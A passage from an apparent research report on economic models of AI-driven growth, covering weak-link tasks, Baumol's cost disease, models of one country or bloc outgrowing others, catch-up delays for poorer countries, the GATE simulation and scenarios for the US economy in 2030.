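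A permanent weak link still leaves room for a large boom. Suppose people keep 5 percent of tasks forever, down from the 19 percent they do now, and every other task becomes free. If all workers move to the remaining tasks, output in the model with σ = 0.3 can rise to at most about eight and a half times its present level. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would take about eight years to reach that limit. Weak links are therefore a stronger argument against growth that keeps accelerating than against a burst of the kind Sutskever described.

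### An AI that can take the remaining jobs

Critics of the model mostly dispute its assumption that the last tasks will be automated slowly. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that in the model one general stock of ideas improves all the machines in a fixed pattern. Researchers cannot target the tasks that hold output back, though success there would be most valuable. The model also lacks a separate feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Coey also suggests that people and machines may do some bottleneck tasks together. For example, an AI that helps an electrician find a fault faster speeds up a bottleneck task without automating it, which the model does not allow for.

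Coey's proposal most relevant to AI copies is to add digital labour as a third way of doing any task. Firms could accumulate digital labour, as they do in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. Coey has not built a model with this extension.

The investor who blogs as Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, against 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor also thinks σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Jones and Tonetti's model supports this claim, since growth explodes in it whenever machines can do every task, even with σ at 0.3. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical worker at general-purpose labour around the end of this decade, and attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to that date.

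The two sides could use the same model. They disagree about whether machines will continue to automate tasks one by one, or whether a general learner will automate the remaining tasks together. The history of tractors and spreadsheets is weak evidence on this question, because each did only what it was designed to do. The case for robots by 2030 is not strong either. It extends a trend in tests of cognitive work to physical work, with support from research on robot dexterity. Jones offers the self-driving car as a precedent for slow automation. More than twenty years have passed since DARPA, the American defence research agency, organised a race for driverless vehicles in 2005.

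### Which tasks might remain

Physical work is the most obvious candidate. Sutskever's examples of jobs for his learner were programming and medicine, and a copy without a body could do only part of a doctor's job. Jones and Tonetti expect people to go on rewiring renovated buildings and running kindergarten classes for at least several decades. Even without robots, this limit would loosen somewhat if displaced office workers retrained for physical jobs. In the example where AI does all cognitive work, with σ = 0.3, output rises by just under a fifth if those workers don't move into physical jobs. It would rise by almost half if they did move and performed equally well with the same machines. Capable robots would remove the limit altogether, leaving land, energy and raw materials as the scarce inputs.

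Somebody also has to check what AI produces. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will become the tightest limit on growth. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. They think chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first because a user can judge them in seconds, whereas few people can judge a year of autonomous engineering work so easily.

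Catalini and colleagues expect that using AI to check AI will create false confidence. A checker that learned from the same material as the worker tends to miss the same mistakes. This problem is especially serious for a workforce of copies, because a thousand instances of one model provide a thousand times the labour but far fewer than a thousand independent opinions, and pooled learning would make them more alike. Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good human checkers to shrink, because firms that automate junior jobs stop training future experts, and current experts hand over what they know as training data.

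The size of the limit would depend on how much checking each unit of output needs. Catalini and colleagues write that if AI did 99 percent of the work, the 1 percent that humans must oversee would still hold growth back. But if checking a piece of work takes 1 percent of the time a person would need to do it, and everybody becomes a checker, output can rise a hundredfold before checking limits it, or twentyfold if checking takes 5 percent. An employer may also need to check only some of the work, because a test of one copy is informative about the others, as Patel argued about hiring.

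Firms can also skip the checking. Catalini and colleagues think many will, because the firm keeps the profit while other people bear much of the harm when something goes wrong. Verification would then not hold back measured output. GDP would rise quickly, but some of it would be worthless or harmful work that nobody had noticed yet. Jones argues that although a chain of weak links delays the benefits of AI, a bad actor with superhuman hacking software needs to break only one link to do great damage. Both arguments are theoretical. Catalini and colleagues do not measure the cost of checking in any industry, so we cannot tell whether verification would stop a boom at twice present output or at fifty times.

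Someone has to be legally responsible for a collapsed bridge or a wrong diagnosis, and Catalini and colleagues expect firms to earn large profits by guaranteeing the work of AI. A guarantee requires money and good information about risk, but not necessarily many hours of human work. One insurer could guarantee the work of a million copies if it could estimate how often they fail. Legal responsibility becomes a weak link when the law requires a licensed person to attend to each case, because the number of licensed people grows slowly. Legislators could remove that requirement, or keep it for as long as voters wanted.

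Finally, customers may value having a person do the work for its own sake. Jones mentions music, art and sport, and Catalini and colleagues expect work based on status and human connection to grow in importance. Hanson and Restrepo disagreed about how much such work would pay, but its effect on growth depends on whether people want more of it as they get richer. If they do, it takes a rising share of spending, and measured growth slows because a nurse or a musician can serve only so many people in a day. This could happen even if everyone had all the manufactured goods and software they could use, so the slowdown would hardly be a failure of AI.

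### Why some sectors would grow much faster than others

Hairdressers cut hair about as fast as they did a century ago but earn far more, because salons have to pay enough to keep staff from leaving for industries where productivity has risen. Haircuts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*, after the economist William Baumol. Where σ is below 1, customers switch away from the expensive service only a little, so it takes up a growing share of spending and employment and slows the growth of the whole economy.

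The two-task formula shows how large the drag can be. Suppose one sector uses AI and its productivity grows by 20 percent a year, compounded continuously, while productivity in the other stays constant. Workers move freely between the sectors, which start out equal, and σ is 0.5.

| Year | Productivity in the AI sector | Share of workers in the AI sector | Total output | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
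| 0 | 1 | 50 percent | 1.0 | 10 percent |
| 7 | 4 | 33 percent | 1.8 | 6.7 percent |
| 14 | 16 | 20 percent | 2.6 | 4 percent |
| 23 | 100 | 9 percent | 3.3 | 1.8 percent |
| 46 | 10,000 | 1 percent | 3.9 | 0.2 percent |

The AI sector never slows down, but growth in total output falls because customers spend a shrinking share of their income on things that have become nearly free. Total output approaches 4, the figure in the earlier table for the case where half of all tasks become free and the workers move.

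A sector can sustain rapid progress for thirty years without lifting the national growth rate much, as has already happened with computers. In Jones and Tonetti's data, total factor productivity grew by 12.8 percent a year in computer manufacturing between 1987 and 2017, but by only 1.7 percent in retail. In private business as a whole, it has grown by an average of 1.2 percent a year since 1950. If AI copies spread first through software and office work, very fast growth there would therefore be weak evidence that a general boom had begun. Faster productivity growth in sectors where it has always been slow, such as construction and care, would be better evidence, because copies would then be relieving the bottlenecks.

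Workers in the slow sectors benefit from the cost disease while it lasts. The same can happen within a single occupation, because most jobs combine several tasks. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet Jones notes that there are now more of them and that they earn more. Software reads scans, but radiologists also do other tasks, which have become more valuable. Jones thinks automating 75 percent of the tasks in a job can raise its wage. He expects Uber drivers to fare worse, since a self-driving car does the whole job. An AI that could learn any job would put workers in many more occupations in the same position as the drivers.

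## Models of one country growing faster than the rest

The models above treat the economy as a single country. Judging Sutskever's remark about friendlier rules takes at least two.

Suppose country A produces 150 and country B produces 100. If both grow by 2 percent a year, or both by 20 percent, A will still produce one and a half times as much as B in a hundred years.

A country's growth rate can rise with its own output when output buys more workers and more research. If growth is 2 percent a year for every 100 units of output, country A, with an output of 150, starts at 3 percent growth, and country B, with an output of 100, starts at 2 percent.

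| Year | Output of A | Growth of A | Output of B | Growth of B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 3 percent | 100 | 2 percent | 1.5 |
| 10 | 214 | 4.3 percent | 125 | 2.5 percent | 1.7 |
| 20 | 375 | 7.5 percent | 167 | 3.3 percent | 2.3 |
| 30 | 1,500 | 30 percent | 250 | 5 percent | 6 |

B follows the same path as A with a constant delay of just under 17 years. A's lead still widens because growth is accelerating, so 17 years of growth multiply an economy by much more in year 30 than at the start. If both countries later settled at the same high growth rate, the ratio of A's economy to B's would stop rising.

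A and B have no contact in this example. B cannot copy A's technology, and neither sells the other anything.

### A follower that can copy

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, models a leading bloc and a follower that can copy it. He asks when a head start in AI fades and when it reinforces itself, and he calls the second case a decisive economic advantage.

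The model tracks three gaps between the blocs. The technology gap, $x$, is the difference in how much a unit of labour gets done, whether a person or an AI supplies it. The deployment gap, $z$, is the difference in how widely the two economies use AI, and the hardware gap, $h$, is the difference in the chips, data centres and power available to run it. All are in logarithms, so 0 means the blocs are level, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Leaving out the initial head start, the gaps change each year by

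$\dot{x} = \lambda_x x + \beta z, \qquad \dot{z} = \lambda_z z + \rho x, \qquad \dot{h} = \lambda_h h + \mu y,$

where $y$ is the income gap.

The three λ terms describe how a gap changes on its own. They are normally negative, so the gap shrinks, because the follower copies the leader and the leader runs out of new places to use AI. At $\lambda_x = -0.14$, half the technology gap disappears in five years. A positive $\lambda_x$ means self-improvement, where better AI helps its owner build still better AI.

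The other terms link the gaps to one another. Deployment produces experience that improves the technology (β), so β has roughly the same effect for a bloc as pooled learning has for a developer. Better technology leads to wider deployment (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If the leader's advantage in deployment outgrows its advantage in hardware, it cannot run all the AI it wants. Its deployment then falls back, and it learns only from the copies it can run.

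Suppose hardware is plentiful and the leader has a technology gap of $x$. That gap can sustain a deployment gap of $\rho x/|\lambda_z|$, the point at which new deployment balances the follower's catching up. Experience from this deployment adds $\beta\rho x/|\lambda_z|$ to the technology gap each year, while copying removes $|\lambda_x|x$. The lead shrinks only if copying removes more than experience adds, which means

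$\lambda_x \lambda_z > \beta\rho.$

For the lead to fade, Sytsma also requires $\lambda_x + \lambda_z$ to be negative. If both gaps would shrink by about 15 percent a year on their own, $\lambda_x \lambda_z$ is 0.0225. When $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is smaller, and the lead fades. When $\beta$ is 0.2 and $\rho$ is 0.4, their product is 0.08, which is larger, and the lead grows even though the follower copies just as fast.

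When hardware is scarce, the leader has to turn its income into hardware before it can learn more, and the condition for its lead to grow becomes $\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$. If β is still 0.2, the hardware gap also shrinks by 15 percent a year, and μ is 0.05, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.015, so the lead that grew with plentiful hardware now fades. Scarcity helps the follower in this case, but if the leader reinvested its income fast enough, the follower could not afford the hardware to catch up.

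Sytsma gets four cases by combining the state of hardware with the speed at which ordinary capital, such as factories, adjusts.

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts fast | Learning and deployment can drive the blocs apart | Income must first buy hardware, which can slow the lead or entrench it |
| Capital adjusts slowly | The same condition decides the outcome, but income gaps open later | The same loop works with delays, and the condition has no simple form |

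Slow investment therefore gives a follower more time, but does not save it if learning and deployment already reinforce each other strongly enough.

### What the simulations show

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the values at random from wide ranges.

| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technology gap's own tendency ($\lambda_x$) | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research goes out of date; estimates of self-improving AI |
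| Deployment gap's own tendency ($\lambda_z$) | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| Hardware gap's own tendency ($\lambda_h$) | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
| Learning from deployment (β) and deployment from better technology (ρ) | 0 to 1 each | No precedent |
| Income into hardware (μ) | 0.003 to 0.1 | Current cloud spending, up to wartime mobilisation |
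| Force of a hardware shortage | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |
| Output of an AI worker relative to a person | 1 to 16 times | Round-the-clock work, and up to four times the efficiency |

The leader's head start lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. The blocs converge in 20 to 24 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how fast capital adjusts. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income reaches a hundred times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. The remaining runs count as divergence, but on average the leader is only 30 percent ahead after 20 years. A longer head start makes extreme gaps more common but hardly affects how often the blocs converge.

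These shares depend largely on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities. Five-eighths of the range for $\lambda_x$ is positive, and any positive value makes the lead grow when hardware is plentiful. The average values of β and ρ multiply to 0.25, while the opposing term from copying and saturation is at most 0.30 × 0.36, or 0.108. Someone who thought experience from deployment added little to AI's abilities would choose a lower range for β and find far more convergence.

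Lasting dominance is possible without self-improvement. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 82 had a negative $\lambda_x$. In 80 of these, the leader used its income to buy hardware, ran more AI on it, and improved the technology with the AI's experience. Only two relied on learning and deployment alone, since a leader that deploys fast soon runs short of hardware. This limit matters for Patel's idea of an intelligence explosion from broad deployment alone. Dominance without self-improvement is also rare, even with such generous ranges. An estimated 1,500 of the 4,000 runs had a negative $\lambda_x$, and roughly one in twenty of them ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with almost four in five of the others.

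In the runs with a hundredfold gap, Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. He considered two packages of measures. The first, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its building of infrastructure. The second, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards and procurement rules to keep the leader's AI out of third countries.

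| Response at a fivefold gap | Hundredfold gaps prevented, with self-improvement | Hundredfold gaps prevented, without self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3 percent | 30 percent |
| Strong denial | 12 percent | 93 percent |
| Weak containment | 0.3 percent | 10 percent |
| Strong containment | 0.8 percent | 19 percent |

With self-improvement, strong denial prevents about a quarter of the extreme gaps if the follower acts early, but its success rate falls quickly with delay. Without self-improvement, a moderate delay makes strong denial only slightly less effective, though it reduces the effectiveness of weaker denial more. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than force. That conclusion fits the runs with self-improvement better than the runs without it, where tripling the strength of denial at the fivefold mark raised its success rate from 30 to 93 percent. The figures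 in the right-hand column are based on only about 80 runs.

All of this assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labour, so no necessary task is left to hold the leading country back. In an appendix, Sytsma drops this assumption and finds that imperfect substitution does not necessarily prevent dominance, because a lead in deployment has less effect at first but almost its full effect once AI does most of the work. This holds only if the elasticity of substitution between human and AI labour is above 1. If it is below 1, the same formula gives the opposite result, because each additional copy adds less the more AI the leader already uses. A lead in deployment would then stop widening the income gap, and only better technology could keep widening it. The tasks that limit growth within a country would therefore also limit its lead over others.

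### More than half of world output

The two blocs in Sytsma's model do not trade goods, but trade is central to an argument by Tom Davidson. Davidson is a researcher at Forethought and co-authored the model, described earlier, that includes several kinds of research. Sytsma cites him for the idea that a country that grows faster than others could become dominant through economic size alone.

Davidson starts from accelerating growth like that in the table of A and B. Suppose the leader's economy is 50 percent larger and both countries grow by 3 percent a year. The leader is then about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings. The leader then produces 128 times as much as the follower, or over 99 percent of their joint output.

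Trade complicates models of one country outgrowing the rest, because countries that trade freely grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and grow faster as the larger bloc. Davidson therefore puts the threshold at half of world output. A country or bloc above that threshold could outgrow the rest even without trading with them, and it could insist on terms of trade that preserve its lead.

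The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could pass half alone if it led in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the country's share would reach about 70 percent. The comparison is loose because Britain started from 1 percent and its rise took four centuries.

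No country is self-sufficient. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries, and without trade the United States would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, already knows. Davidson replies that the loss of output could be temporary. If ending trade cut every country's output to a third, a country that had produced more than half of the total would still do so, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also separate from the others gradually. But Davidson assumes that the break would hurt both sides equally. A leading country that lost the machines for making its chips might suffer more than its customers.

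Davidson also considers whether a bloc would worry that its own members could later split in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal members can leave 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can then do the same to the other 25. He thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments might prevent a second split, and a single country would have a government to stop it.

Davidson thinks the strongest objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest is that other countries can copy its technology. The leader has to invent each technology, while a follower starts with a product to examine and the knowledge that it works. According to Davidson, OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, made similar models easier to build even though the company published little about its method. Followers can also buy access to an AI and train another on its answers, or buy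 a robot and take it apart.

To keep growth from spreading abroad, the leading country would have to stop its firms from selling AI to other countries, and those firms would have strong reasons to sell. AI that can do cognitive work is most valuable when combined with factories, materials and manual workers, and most of those are in other countries. Davidson expects American AI to direct German workers in German factories, which would then build the new robots in Germany. To prevent that, the American government would have to forbid profitable deals and make the country poorer for a time. He thinks such a ban is most likely if a US-led bloc extends its chip export controls to keep AI from authoritarian rivals, or if a small group seizes power and wants dominance for itself.

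Copying helps followers only if it is fast enough. One critic of Davidson argued that engineers working at human speed would take months or years to reproduce a product, and that a leader advancing a hundred times faster would have replaced it by then. Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, but accepted that a follower six months behind during a burst of self-improvement might have AI too weak to copy with, and could catch up only after the burst ended. In the case Patel described, which has no self-improvement, the follower's AI would be closer to the leader's, so copying would help the follower more.

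### Ten years behind a faster economy

Poor countries may not be able to use the technology immediately, even if nobody keeps it from them. In *Knowledge gaps, convergence, and growth* (Parello and Venturini, 2025), a follower country's adoption of technology depends on its capital relative to the frontier, so access to knowledge is not always enough.

Rafael Latham-Proença's *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026) models the simplest version of this problem for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Its two main assumptions are that AI raises growth in the frontier economies and that poorer countries receive exactly the same boost $D$ years later.

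The delay arises because, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, firms automate a task once machines do it more cheaply than workers, and machines get cheaper everywhere at the same pace. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that costs 50,000 dollars a year and replaces one worker. In Seattle, where the worker costs 65,000 dollars, the robot is worth buying. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs 2,000 dollars, so the robot's cost would have to halve between four and five times before it was worth buying. Expensive credit, unreliable electricity and a lack of engineers would lengthen the delay. If machine costs halve every three years and the ratio of machine cost to labour cost is ten times as high in one country as in another, the delay is $3 \times \log_2 10$, or about ten years.

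In the central case, frontier growth rises from 2 percent to 18 percent a year over 15 years, and $D$ is ten. Latham-Proença compares a poor country that gets the boost late with the same country getting it immediately. The gap between the two widens for 25 years, until the late path has received the whole boost as well. By then, the ratio of their incomes is

$e^{BD} = e^{0.16 \times 10} \approx 5,$

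where $B$ is the full boost to growth. Nothing in the model closes the gap afterwards.

The 18 percent growth rate comes from one of Korinek and Suh's full-automation scenarios, and Latham-Proença does not present it as a forecast. The figure depends on the assumption that robots can do most physical work. If machines eventually took over only some of the tasks people do now, growth would level off at a lower rate and a delay would cost less.

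| Share of today's human tasks automated | Final growth rate | Income ratio after a 5-year delay | Income ratio after a 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 18 percent | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 75 percent | 12.1 percent | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 50 percent | 7.7 percent | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The future size of the gap depends on whether the boost to growth lasts, and Coefficient Giving describes four possibilities. If growth stays high everywhere, the fivefold gap becomes permanent. If the boost fades, the poorer country keeps growing fast for a while after the frontier has slowed down, and the gap closes. If growth keeps accelerating, the gap widens rapidly. Poorer countries might also grow faster than the frontier after the transition, as standard growth theory predicts for countries short of capital, but Latham-Proença doubts that this would happen by itself, because the gains from AI are built into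 expensive machines.

The model also leaves out trade, which would spread some of the benefit. *AI meets trade* (2026), a paper from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, finds that countries slow to adopt AI can still gain from cheaper imports made with it. The paper projects that AI will raise growth in income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year over the next decade, depending on the country. At those rates, the fastest and slowest countries would be only about 9 percent further apart after ten years. The fivefold gap therefore depends on a much larger AI boom than the paper projects, as well as on slow adoption.

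### What friendlier rules could change

Sutskever's remark could mean that a country reaches a higher level of output, grows faster for some years, or permanently ranks higher among countries. The three models differ in which of these outcomes friendlier rules can produce.

In Sytsma's simulations, the leader gets a temporary head start in deployment partly because of its better rules. This head start cannot change whether the gaps between blocs grow or shrink, which depends on copying, learning and reinvestment. If the blocs are converging, the benefit of better rules eventually disappears.

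Permanently friendlier rules would have a larger effect. In the earlier example, both gaps shrink by 15 percent a year and β and ρ are 0.1. If hardware is plentiful and friendlier rules add 0.05 to the deployment gap every year, the country with those rules grows faster for several decades and ends up with about 2.7 times the other's income, but the ratio then stops rising. With β at 0.2 and ρ at 0.4, even a brief advantage keeps growing until hardware runs short. A few years of friendlier rules could then decide which country leads, and the other could not recover its position just by copying those rules later.

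In Latham-Proença's model, rules that delay automation by five years leave a country with less than half the income it would have had, but its growth rate recovers completely. A permanent ban on automating a quarter of the tasks people now do would hold growth at 12.1 percent while other countries reached 18, and the income gap would widen by about 6 percent a year for as long as the ban lasted. More permissive rules cannot make a 50,000-dollar robot worth buying where a worker costs 2,000. In the poorest countries, better electricity and cheaper credit might shorten the delay more than any change in AI law.

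Davidson distinguishes rules about using AI from rules about selling it. A country that lets its firms deploy AI freely at home will probably grow faster. Letting them sell freely abroad as well makes it richer still, but other countries learn to make what it makes, and robots in a German factory add to German output whoever owns them. To keep its lead, the country would need strict export rules, which its own AI companies would probably dislike. Even then, the lead might not last. Davidson expects any leader to run out of new technology to discover eventually. Other countries would then catch up, unless the leader had already used its advantage to claim resources that nobody owns yet, such as the solar energy that never reaches the Earth.

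## Simulated national economies and expert forecasts

Much of growth theory compares long-run states of the economy, while a simulation calculates what happens in the years between them. The modeller specifies what AI can do at the start, how investment improves it, and how output depends on the work of people and machines. A computer then calculates one period's output, allocates part of it to chips, factories and research, and uses the larger stock of these to calculate the next period's output. Jones and Tonetti's projections and Sytsma's model of rival blocs are simulations of this kind, but neither represents the AI itself in much detail.

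### From spending on chips to automated work

*GATE* (2025) presents Epoch AI's "Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model", a simulation of the world economy that derives AI's abilities from spending on computers. Its three modules convert investment into computing, computing into automated tasks, and automated tasks into output. Higher output then pays for more investment.

The first module measures *effective compute*, which is the number of operations computers perform, adjusted upwards as better software gets more out of each operation. A leading AI chip at the time cost about 30,000 dollars and performed $10^{15}$ operations a second, or about $10^{18}$ operations a year for each dollar. Research lowers the price of effective compute through better software, which improves every chip already installed, and better hardware, which improves only chips bought afterwards.

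Expanding fast costs extra. For ordinary capital, adding an amount $I$ to a stock $K$ costs

$I + \dfrac{a I^2}{2K},$

where $a$ is roughly the number of years in which the economy can double its capital without serious extra costs. If $a$ is 2, adding 10 percent to the stock in a year costs 10 percent more than the equipment's normal price. Doubling the stock in a year costs twice the normal price. The model treats computing in a similar way, and also limits how much heat the world's computers can give off.

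The second module assumes that AI trained with more effective compute can do more kinds of work. If $C$ is the effective compute behind the best model, including what it gains from extra running time, and $T$ is the amount that would automate every task, the automated share is

$f = f_0 + (1 - f_0)\left(1 - \dfrac{\log_{10}(T/C)}{\Delta}\right).$

Here $f_0$ is the share of tasks that machines already do, and $\Delta$ is the number of tenfold increases in compute between the first new automation and full automation. Suppose $T$ is $10^{36}$ operations, $C$ has reached $10^{33}$ and $f_0$ is 10 percent. If $\Delta$ is 6, AI can do 55 percent of tasks, but if $\Delta$ is 3, new automation is only about to begin and the share is still 10 percent. Full automation takes three more tenfold increases in both cases, so with a smaller $\Delta$ the transition starts later and is more abrupt.

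Extra inference compute can partly make up for a smaller training run. In one example from *GATE*, a hundred times as much inference compute has the same effect as ten times as much training compute. But each digital worker then needs more compute, so the same amount of inference compute supports fewer of them. The number of digital workers on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to produce one person's output.

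The third module calculates output from

$Y = A\,E^{1-\alpha-\mu}K^{\alpha}F^{\mu},$

where $E$ combines the output of all labour tasks, $K$ is ordinary capital and $F$ is land or another resource that nobody can produce more of. Within an automated task, people and digital workers simply add up. Between tasks, σ is below 1, so the tasks that AI cannot yet do are weak links. By default, displaced workers move at once to those tasks. Users can also choose the opposite extreme, in which displaced workers never work again.

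Once AI can do every task, the economy can accumulate labour, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. If land ($F$) plays no part in production, growth eventually settles at a high rate. If land's exponent in the production function ($\mu$) is 0.1, doubling everything except land raises output by 87 percent rather than 100, and growth gradually slows.

### Why GATE predicts such fast growth

According to the sceptical podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, world output grows by 23 percent in 2027 under the model's default settings. Epoch AI writes in its account of the results that explosive growth may occur in a wider range of scenarios than it had expected.

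The main driver is investment. The model's best plan for 2025 was to invest 25 trillion dollars in AI, half of what the world's workers earn in a year. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, one of the largest commitments at the time, was 500 billion dollars. The plan makes sense within the model because AI that did all human work would earn much of the 50 trillion dollars a year now paid to workers. An investor certain of that outcome would give up a great deal of present consumption to reach it sooner.

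Unlike any actual investor, the single planner in *GATE* knows how much computing full automation requires and wants to maximise everyone's consumption over time. The planner also does not have to borrow, compete with rivals, or worry that other firms will copy its research. Firms invested far less than 25 trillion dollars in 2025, so the model's figure for 2027 presumably describes an economy that already differed from the real one in 2025.

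Users can make the planner more cautious. One option reduces the return the planner expects from research, because a private company would capture only part of the benefit. Another makes the planner unsure whether AI will automate every task. Epoch AI reports that explosive growth can still occur under this uncertainty, with more than a fifth of yearly economic output reinvested in AI.

But the simulation always reaches full automation once there is enough computing. The planner is uncertain about this at first and gradually learns it. The option therefore shows how doubt could delay investment, but not what would happen if a permanent weak link really did remain.

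The model also assumes that technology outside AI never improves, so AI cannot speed up medicine or materials science, and the model may understate growth as a result. But it ignores the supply of training data, which could delay automation, especially of jobs that nobody has recorded in detail. It also treats physical work the same as office work, so AI can automate bricklaying as soon as total compute is large enough.

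When Epoch AI released the model, it called its findings preliminary and was still unsure how robust they were. The findings included a prediction that investment in computing alone might exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. In a later article on whether AI could rebuild the software, Epoch AI said the model had more than forty parameters and some options that make it "especially unstable". With so many uncertain parameters, the model is more useful for finding which assumptions produce fast growth than for predicting when it will happen.

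### Three scenarios for the United States in 2030

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a simulation that takes AI's abilities as inputs and follows their effects on jobs and pay. The economists who wrote it include Anton Korinek and Charles Jones, whose work appears earlier in this report. They state that the views are their own and attach no probabilities to their three scenarios.

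The model divides American workers into the 62 percent in cognitive occupations, such as management, teaching, sales and office work, and everyone else. In the model, AI affects only the cognitive occupations. Each scenario is a set of assumptions about the start of 2030.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all human tasks that AI affects | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
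| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Share of all human work done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New human tasks for each automated one | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

All three scenarios start from the estimate that in mid-2026 AI affects 14 percent of tasks and people use it for 10 percent of the work in those tasks, so it takes part in 1.4 percent of all human work. The 14 percent comes from records of how people use Claude, and the 10 percent is a cautious reading of government surveys of firms. To reach 30 percent by 2030, AI's share of work would have to double about every nine and a half months. In the modest scenario, it would only have to triple in three and a half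 years.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5. Korinek and colleagues apply it more widely than *GATE* does, by treating each performance of a task as a separate input. A contract that AI reviews and one that a lawyer reviews are therefore imperfect substitutes, just as contract review and bookkeeping are. An office that used AI for half its contracts could not make up for slow progress on the rest by speeding up the AI's reviews a thousandfold. Slow adoption alone therefore limits output.

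To a first approximation, AI raises total factor productivity by

$0.6 \times m \times d \times a,$

where 0.6 is the labour share, $m$ is the share of tasks AI affects, $d$ is the share of that work for which people use AI, and $a$ is the logarithm of the productivity gain. In the extreme scenario this is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.14. The exact solution is a gain of 13 percent.

| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
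|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Labour share (60 percent without AI) | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1 percent | +5.9 percent | +33.6 percent |
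| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9 percent | 4.5 percent | 17.9 percent |

Even in the extreme scenario, growth reaches only half the usual threshold for explosive growth. But it reaches that level with σ well below 1, no robots and almost no contribution from faster research, which supports the view that a large burst of growth is possible despite weak links. The model cannot show how long the burst would last. It stops in 2030, largely because robots might change the results after that, and it limits AI to cognitive work throughout.

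AI adds little to research in this model because research gets the same share of GDP as it would without AI. When AI raises GDP by a third, the research budget also rises by a third, but more research raises the stock of ideas slowly. By 2030 that stock is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. The model also has no loop in which AI improves AI. Korinek co-wrote the model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth does explode. He and his co-authors on this model say their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a summary for the public, notes that the extreme scenario would likely require self-improving AI. The scenario assumes the results of such improvement without explaining how it would happen.

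### Who gains in the extreme scenario

Total labour income in the extreme scenario is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, because labour's 45 percent share of the larger economy is about the same amount as its 60 percent share of the smaller one. Nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher than it would have been.

Cognitive workers lose roughly as much as other workers gain. Total pay in cognitive occupations falls 31 percent below what it would be without AI, through lower wages and fewer jobs. Workers outside those occupations, such as electricians and nurses' aides, earn much more, because demand for their work rises as the economy grows richer and displaced office workers cannot quickly move into their jobs. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would replace cognitive workers' lost income.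 Such a transfer would be roughly equal to the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, and it has no precedent as a response to a new technology.

How fast wages adjust determines how the loss divides between low pay and unemployment. The main version assumes that each year the cognitive wage moves halfway toward the level at which everyone would find work. If wages adjusted immediately, cognitive pay would fall by 42 percent, but unemployment in the group would be only 2.6 percent. If wages adjusted very slowly, those still working would earn slightly more than without AI, but 24 percent of the group would have no job.

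These estimates leave out the possibility that unemployed workers spend less and so cause further unemployment. They also assume that a worker who changes occupation earns the full wage of the new one immediately. An accountant who retrained as an electrician would probably start on less than that, so the model may understate the cost to individuals. However, according to Anthropic, some economists who reviewed a draft doubted that the occupations AI affects would shrink at all.

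### How fast firms could build the machines

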